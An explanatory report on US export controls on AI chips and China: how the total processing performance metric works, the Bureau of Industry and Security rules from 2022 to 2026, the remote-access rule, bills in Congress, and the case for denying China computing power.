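# Export controls and AI competition between the United States, China and allied states

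## AI chips, export controls and the forums where AI is negotiated

Export controls on artificial intelligence restrict which foreign buyers may obtain the hardware that advanced AI requires. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022, at first to AI chips and the machines that make them, and later also to the memory inside the chips and to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls, justifies them on military grounds. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. The United States also presses allied governments to adopt matching rules, and it talks with China about the dangers of AI. These policies raise the questions of whether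 the United States should sell advanced chips to China and whether international work on AI safety should include China.

### Why computing power matters

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, step by step to fit a large body of data. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. As *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains, graphics processing units (GPUs) have become the standard hardware for both because they perform many such multiplications in parallel. The paper cites estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every six to ten months. It finds that the best data-centre chips from Nvidia, the leading designer,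 take about 17 months to double in speed at the 16-bit precision common in AI. Better chips alone therefore do not keep up with demand, and a developer at the frontier has to buy more of them each year.

Training a frontier model already takes tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware behind AI. Inference also needs chips, and needs more as the number of users grows. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* adds that inference has become central to training, because developers now have a model produce many trial answers and train it further on the good ones. A shortage of compute therefore limits a country's ability both to build models and to use them.

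### One chip and the countries that make it

AI chips are commonly compared with Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chip, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures it in Taiwan. The logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, has some 80 billion transistors, according to *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a datasheet from the vendor PNY.

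Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die, according to the Institute for Progress. Each stack is a pile of memory chips, joined to the logic die by thousands of very fine connections through a thin layer of silicon underneath. These connections carry data to the arithmetic units fast enough to keep them busy. The leading makers of HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Chinese memory makers are some way behind, and the lack of HBM is now a main bottleneck in Chinese chip production.

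TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch firm ASML. To print transistors as small as the H100's, TSMC uses lithography machines, which project a circuit's pattern onto silicon with light. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells them. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use an older kind. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

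The finished chips go to a server maker such as Super Micro (also Californian) or one of several Taiwanese manufacturers. A typical server holds eight H100s, and a data-centre operator links hundreds or thousands of servers into one system.

The United States designs the leading chips and has a share of the memory and server businesses. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands account for most of the rest of the supply chain. If Washington barred only its own companies from selling to China, a Chinese designer could still order chips in Taiwan, buy memory in South Korea and equip a factory with Dutch machines. The allies can close these routes through their own laws, as the Dutch government did when it blocked exports of ASML's EUV machines. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, this decision should in principle keep China from making chips of the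 two most advanced generations. Alternatively, the United States can extend its own law to goods that never pass through its territory.

### How an export control works in law

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A seller has to check several things to determine whether a sale needs an export licence, which is government permission for that particular export. For example, a Taiwanese manufacturer would have to make these checks before selling servers with H100 chips to a data-centre company in Malaysia.

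A seller first checks whether the item is on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of controlled goods, which gives each entry a number. AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them, such as the H100 servers, fall under 4A090. Since December 2024, 3A090 has also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on its own. Other entries cover the machines for making advanced chips.

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. It applies to H100 chips that have never been in the United States because the H100 is an American design. A foreign-made chip under US jurisdiction stays there even after a foreign company builds it into a board or server, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

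Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the states under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 countries in this group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), AI chips also need a licence for two wider groups, D:1 and D:4, and, since 19 November 2026, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS added these five because it sees a high risk of diversion there, meaning that someone sends the chips on to an undeclared destination or user. The Malaysian order therefore needs a licence, unless the buyer belongs to a company with its headquarters in the United States and the seller files monthly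 reports.

The licence requirement also depends on the end user, so moving the order to a friendlier country would not always avoid it. Since November 2023, a company has needed a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. If the Malaysian company is a subsidiary of a Chinese one, for example, it also needs a licence for a data centre in France. Some exporters doubted that this rule still applied after BIS stopped enforcing a later set of rules, but BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it does (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

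A Chinese company can rent remote access to chips in another country without owning or importing any. For years this was a large gap in the controls. Companies in places such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a control on end use. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to supply more than a set amount of compute to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The document refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI. This has been the Trump administration's official name for all artificial intelligence since September 2026.

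When a sale needs a licence, BIS reviews the application under a stated policy, which often matters more than the licence requirement itself. A presumption of approval makes the licence nearly a formality, a presumption of denial is nearly a ban, and under case-by-case review officials weigh each application. For the five newly listed countries, officials are to consider the effect on national security, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement. A government can therefore allow or restrict sales without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, for example, BIS moved certain chips for China to case-by-case review.

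BIS can also restrict particular foreign organisations by putting them on the Entity List. They may not then receive controlled items without a licence, which is hard for most of them to get. Reuters reports that in late November 2026 the US government listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, along with its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries, which in effect stops further shipments. Authorities have investigated Megaspeed for more than two years over suspected diversion to China.

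### Measuring a chip: TPP and H100-equivalents

To write a rule about "advanced" chips, BIS needed a number that it could read off a datasheet. It chose total processing performance (TPP). The definition, which appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

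MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Datasheets normally include the doubling already, so in practice TPP is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 TPP, the main threshold, with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

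Nvidia advertises a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut by which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Nvidia notes on another datasheet that the speed is half as high without it. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, about 989 trillion operations a second. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, since the chip does twice as many operations of half the length.

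Nvidia designed the H20 for export to China under these limits. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists its TPP as 2,368, which corresponds to 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and is a little under half the threshold. The exact figure is no accident. BIS had worried, in the reading of CSET's *BIS 2023 Update Explainer*, that Chinese companies could gather weaker chips in large numbers, so it drew further lines below 4,800. These lines combine TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic die in square millimetres. At the H20's density of 2.9, control begins at a TPP of 2,400, and the chip stays below that by 32 points. (BIS has other powers by which it can still demand a licence for such a chip.)

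The cap on remote access is also set in TPP. A data centre, or a group of linked data centres, needs a licence once it gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is roughly 750 H100s (15,800 TPP each), or about 95 eight-chip servers. It is also a little over 200 of Nvidia's B300s, which have some 3.5 times the TPP of an H100. A training run on 20,000 H100s would use about 26 times the cap. Under the current wording, a company could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. That would suit inference better than training, which requires chips to exchange data constantly.

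| Chip or limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Main control threshold | 4,800 | 0.30 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 56,000 | 3.5 |
| Cap on remote access | 12,000,000 | about 750 |

The last column is in H100-equivalents (H100e), the unit analysts usually use to compare the compute of companies and countries. One H100e is the compute of one H100, measured by peak 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI divides the TPP of each type of chip by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Huawei's Ascend 950, the most powerful Chinese AI chip of 2026, is about half an H100e.

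Both measures are based on a chip's theoretical computing speed and leave out memory. This matters most for inference, because a model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly to produce text, and the speed of the memory often limits how fast it can do so. The H20 has more memory than the H100, and its memory is faster, at 4.0 terabytes a second against 3.35. The Institute for Progress found the H20 about 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, although it counts as only 0.15 H100e. For Huawei's chips, H100e probably overstates performance, because Epoch AI considers the company's software much less mature than Nvidia's, so more of the theoretical speed is wasted. A total in H100e is therefore a better guide to how much training a country can do than to how many users it can serve. BIS has begun to take memory into account. Its rule on case-by-case review for China (Bureau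 of Industry and Security, 2026) sets a limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second on memory bandwidth as well as a limit of 21,000 on TPP.

### Where governments negotiate about AI

A government can impose chip controls alone or with a few allies, but agreements on the dangers of AI need a forum where states meet. These forums differ mainly in who may take part. The United Nations is open to all states, including China and the United States. The AI summits, a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, are by invitation, and the host government decides whether to invite China. Like-minded clubs admit only states with similar political systems or alliances. The best-known example is the G7, made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Washington and Beijing also hold bilateral talks. These are the natural setting for an incident channel,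 an agreed line through which two governments warn each other of serious AI incidents. They are also where chip controls and AI safety can most easily be negotiated together.

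## The United States rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The United States has changed its chip rules almost every year since 2022. Several times BIS set a limit, companies found chips or arrangements that stayed within it, and a later rule restricted those too. BIS has also eased its controls. It never enforced the broadest rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025, and has since let some restricted chips into China again.

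### October 2022: speed and interconnect

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered AI chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. A chip needed a licence for China if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800, on the scale now called TPP, and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters most in training. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip before the H100, needed a licence because it scored 4,992 and had an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second.

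Since the rules covered only chips that reached both thresholds, Nvidia needed to get below just one. It sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, an H100 with its interconnect cut from 900 to 400. Both kept the full computing speed of the original chips. Training on them took more engineering, because programmers had to schedule the slower data exchanges so that the processors did not sit idle, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

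### October 2023: tighter thresholds

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect threshold, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. This ended sales of the A800 and H800. The lower thresholds based on performance density covered many weaker chips too, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under them. The new rule limited neither memory speed nor interconnect, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast memory and the H100's full interconnect of 900 gigabytes a second. This made the H20 good for inference, though it was poor for training.

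The same rule introduced the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, but left open whether they could rent chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule applied to exports "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly include chips that another company owned and rented to that entity. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology.

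Many companies acted on that reading. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review, and operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Some of the chips probably went on to China, but a Chinese company that could rent them legally had less reason to smuggle them.

### December 2024: memory

By late 2024 BIS was also trying to limit what China could make for itself. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) summarises the aims of the next package of rules as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The package took effect on 2 December 2024, although companies had until the end of the month to comply with parts of it. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*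 (2024) lists eight new and eight revised entries on the list of controlled goods, covering high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chipmaking equipment and related software. BIS also added two foreign direct product rules, which extended its controls on equipment made abroad.

The memory control targeted Chinese AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Chinese buyers, including Huawei, had expected the rule and stockpiled Samsung's memory in the months before. The control also applied only to HBM sold separately. Memory already packaged with a processor counted as part of that chip, so every H20 Nvidia shipped still brought HBM into China.

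China could also obtain chips by designing them at home and ordering them from a foreign manufacturer. Sophgo, a Chinese company, had ordered logic dies from TSMC that ended up in Huawei's AI chips. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore required chip manufacturers to do more checks. They had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless, for example, the designer was on an approved list or the chip had few enough transistors.

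### January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

In the same month, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the "Diffusion Rule"). Earlier rules had targeted China and a limited number of other countries, but this one required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It also set out who was exempt and who could expect to get a licence.

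Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could receive unlimited quantities of chips. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. Every other country, including India, Israel and Poland, had a default allocation of 790 million TPP. This is about 50,000 H100s, or two and a half times the 20,000-chip training run in the previous section. A government could double its country's allocation by making security commitments to Washington.

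Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception for small orders, which let one customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without the order counting towards the limits. Large cloud companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. A company could sell AI services almost anywhere, but its largest clusters would stay in places that the United States trusted.

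The rule also controlled model weights, the parameters of a finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the chips that trained it, so a chip control does little if the weights leak or a company exports them. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. That much training would take 20,000 H100s nearly five months at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. Open-weight models were exempt. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to closed models trained abroad on American chips.

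Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Industry and several partner governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster. The replacement took eighteen months. During that time most third countries had no limit on the number of chips they could import, and exporters had little official guidance on rental. BIS did tell them in May 2025 to look more closely at customers with data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review.

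### April to July 2025: the H20 ban and its reversal

BIS can require a licence for a product without changing its published thresholds, by informing a company that it needs one. It did this in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, or any other chip with comparable memory or interconnect speed, to China. This addressed the gap that Nvidia had exploited with the H20 since 2023. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders as a result.

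The ban lasted three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. A decision made by letter is quick, can single out one chip and is easy to reverse. Neither the ban nor its reversal changed the text of the chip thresholds.

The table compares the chips that Nvidia made for China with the originals and with the H200, the subject of the next decision.

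| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Licence needed for China since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | its launch in late 2023 |

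### January 2026: the H200 rule

Policy loosened further at the end of 2025. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended for a year a rule extending Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Officials presented the sales as a way to protect American leadership in AI.

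The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, moved applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is just high enough to include AMD's MI325X, which has 20,919. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are well above it, at about 36,000 for the B200.

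An applicant must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve an American customer. Total exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped for use in the United States since the product first went on sale there. For example, if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to half a million to China.

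This cap also ends the practice of designing special chips for China, at least for sales under this policy. The cap is half of a chip's American sales, so a chip made only for China could not be sold there at all under the policy. BIS also limited the policy to chips already on the market in the United States in January 2026.

Before each shipment to China, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the deal, and it may test a sample rather than every chip. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips must enter the United States before going to China. This lets the government collect the 25 per cent payment, which does not appear in the BIS rule, as a tariff when the chips enter the country.

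The remaining conditions concern the buyer, who may not use the chips for military purposes or give military users remote access. The exporter must submit a description of the buyer's customer checks and a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that model weights trained on them will not go to undisclosed users without permission from BIS. A laboratory can check a chip's speed reliably, but once the chips are in China, BIS depends largely on the buyer's account of who uses them.

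The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries and for shipments from third countries to China. For much of 2026, a Chinese company could apply to buy H200s for use at home and, on the common reading of the law, rent the more powerful Blackwell chips in Malaysia without a licence. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences, Eastland reported in December 2026 in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

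### May 2026: guidance on Chinese companies abroad

The Diffusion Rule caused a further problem because it remained in the regulations unenforced. In January 2025 BIS had moved the requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad from its original section into the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters asked whether the older one had lapsed too. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) attributes this to industry-wide confusion about how to apply the policy.

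The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, that the requirement had applied throughout. Data centres that already held such chips could keep using them until further notice, if they otherwise complied with the rules. The guidance did not mention Chinese companies that rented chips from someone else.

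### November 2026: remote access

Six months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with rental in an interim rule, which it announced on 15 November 2026 and filed for public inspection the next day. The rule's text makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, which Morrison Foerster confirms was on 19 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have a 90-day deadline, which Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reported as a delay to the rule itself. The rule applies while BIS collects comments, until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise it.

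A data centre with more than 12 million TPP needs a licence to serve Chinese-headquartered companies. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 chips each, exceed this limit. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import more than twice that much TPP each year without a licence.

The licence requirement can arise long after a sale. Suppose a Malaysian operator owns 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company. Those 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, so the operator needs no licence under this control. If it rents out another 300, the total rises to 12.7 million, and BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that requires a licence, although no chip has moved. The requirement applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it may allow an operator to exceed the limit.

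An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre above the limit. To show that it did not know, it has to obtain the checks that the data centre has made on its customers, including whether anyone from an arms-embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the checks may have to go further, because BIS also counts access by a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies it with models.

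**Exemption for recommender systems.** Shops and social media companies use recommender systems to choose which products or posts to show a user. BIS exempts computing for these systems because it does not see the same national security threat in them. The system may only rank, filter or suggest existing content, and the exporter must report the arrangement. A company such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could therefore rent more computing than the limit allows to rank videos, but not to generate them.

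**Existing operators.** Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would lift.

In the rule, BIS also now maintains that the 2023 requirement always covered rental if a Chinese company was the exclusive or main user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the total compute. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. This position is hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice on cloud computing, and Morrison Foerster call its account of past deployments contestable. Earlier in November, according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia had told data centres to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese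 companies. Data centres that did so would pass the main-use test but would often exceed the new limit. For example, a data centre that rented 49 per cent of its capacity to Chinese companies would exceed 12 million TPP at about 1,550 H100s.

BIS may also lack the legal power for part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act covers the movement of goods, software and technology, while rental is a service that one foreign company sells to another. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it once thought it needed a new law. The drafting was also unusual. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that officials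 disagreed about whether to issue it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to stop diversion. The requirement applies whatever the chips are for, but sales to buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports them. BIS can add more countries, and it threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved organisations.

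BIS also tightened the 2025 rule for chip manufacturers to make it harder for Chinese designers to order chips abroad. Designers can now qualify as "authorized" only if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries. Israel is in neither group, so a side effect is that manufacturers may now need a licence to deliver advanced chips to an Israeli designer that BIS has not individually approved.

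**Repeal of the Diffusion Rule.** The November rule formally removed the tiers, the country allocations and the control on model weights, but BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Much of its power over foreign data centres depends on that scope.

The largest remaining gap may be computing power that Chinese companies rent in the United States. Export controls apply when goods leave the country or change hands abroad, and chips in an American data centre do neither. The new limit therefore does not, by its terms, cover these rentals, according to the National Law Review.

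### Bills before Congress

Everything described so far is agency policy, which an administration can change within days. Congress is now close to writing some of it into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version contained the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns allied sales of chipmaking equipment. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include all three in the final text, according to Eastland. Neither house had voted on that text when this was reported the next day.

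The original version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have let Congress review individual export licences. The Commerce Department would have had to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain exports, and Congress could have blocked them by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A House committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. It would have been a weak check on a president who wanted a sale, because a president can veto a joint resolution.

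The version now in the defence bill would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. This would change little at first, because such chips already face a presumption of denial, but the administration could no longer allow the sales on its own. The White House added provisions on remote access through foreign data centres. If these pass, they could remove some of the doubt about the legal basis of the November rule.

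The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported AI chips have a way to track their location or monitor inventory. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that such tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits.

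The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that BIS had supported, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access itself when the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House has passed it, but it is not among the three bills in the defence package. It will lapse if the Senate does not act before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the same annual bill. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for chips, much as the supply conditions in the H200 rule now do. The politics shifted in the autumn of 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces the new bipartisan pressure to reports that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, the cloud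 company under investigation for diversion, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive. Beijing calls the allegation unfounded. Democrats, whose House leader supports the chip provisions, will control both chambers from January.

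## The case for denying China computing power

The three chip bills in the defence package have the support of a camp that wants China to have as little compute as possible. David Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, urged Congress to pass all three. So did the House Select Committee on China in a report of April 2026. Feith is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, has supplied much of the camp's analysis of chips. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has argued for strict controls since early 2025. Their common argument runs as follows:

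1. A country's compute limits how capable its AI can be.
2. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced compute.
3. The capability of a country's AI will largely decide its military and economic power.
4. By denying China compute, the United States and its allies can therefore keep a lead in power.

### From chips to capability

The belief that compute limits capability rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably with increases in its size, training data and training compute. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to the Commerce Department, bases its support for export controls on these laws. Compute is also the input that Washington is best placed to withhold. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research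 talent, algorithms, applications and electricity.

Chinese developers agree that they are short of chips. Anthropic's submission quotes Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, as saying that Chinese companies may need up to four times as much compute as American ones to get the same result. According to testimony from FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said in January 2026 that the compute gap left at most a 20 per cent chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years. Companies that hope to buy Nvidia's chips have some reason to stress the shortage, but they gain little from telling customers that they are unlikely to lead in AI.

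In January 2025, DeepSeek came close to the best American models at lower cost. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concludes that this supports the case for denying China compute, though it seemed to refute it. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year and that DeepSeek had kept to that trend. He argued that developers spend such savings on stronger models, so the one with more chips still has the advantage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, adds that researchers find efficient methods by running experiments, which also take compute.

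### Who controls the compute

Allied control depends above all on chipmaking machines. China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips, roughly the H100's generation, at scale. The Select Committee credits this to the Dutch ban on selling EUV machines, agreed with Washington in 2019. McGuire thinks China will fail to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them, because Huawei's total output is only a few per cent of Nvidia's. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he says advanced chips are the hardest thing on earth for China to make alone, because it would first have to reproduce the most complicated machines anyone has built.

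Advocates of denial want to close large gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. China spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to the Select Committee, and its share of ASML's sales of older lithography machines rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. Sales of finished chips could add to China's computing power even sooner. McGuire calculated that three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

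### From capability to power

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, imagines a data centre with the abilities of 100 million geniuses. A government could put ten million of them to work on military strategy, ten million on weapons research, ten million on intelligence and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Feith worries more about what governments can do to individuals. AI lets a state combine a person's location, purchases, medical records and social contacts. He expects Beijing to do this without the restraint of courts or elections, and to export the systems. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove that need.

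Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes Anthropic's expectation that a government would field new military capabilities "in weeks, not years" in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His research on earlier general-purpose technologies found that they took decades to spread. Electricity, for example, changed armies gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI quickly, because its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

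Ding's objection is strongest for economies and whole armies, where people have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a technology. It is weaker for hacking. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. A small team could use such a model at once, so a lead of even a few months could matter.

### How large a lead, and how to get it

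McGuire wants the gap in compute to be as large as possible. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, has proposed looser limits. The committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025) describes a plan to sell China chips slightly better than the best it can make at scale, while holding its total compute to 10 per cent of the American level. His later SCALE Act would limit exported chips to 110 per cent of the performance of China's own, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards*. McGuire has criticised this kind of rule because it rewards American chip companies for exaggerating how good Chinese chips are. The bill partly addresses this by having the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence measure China's capabilities together.

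Anthropic wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models in 2028. In May 2026 it estimated the lead as "at least several months", which is surprisingly short if compute matters so much and China has so little. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, remote access and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. It alleges that Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these answers from American models.

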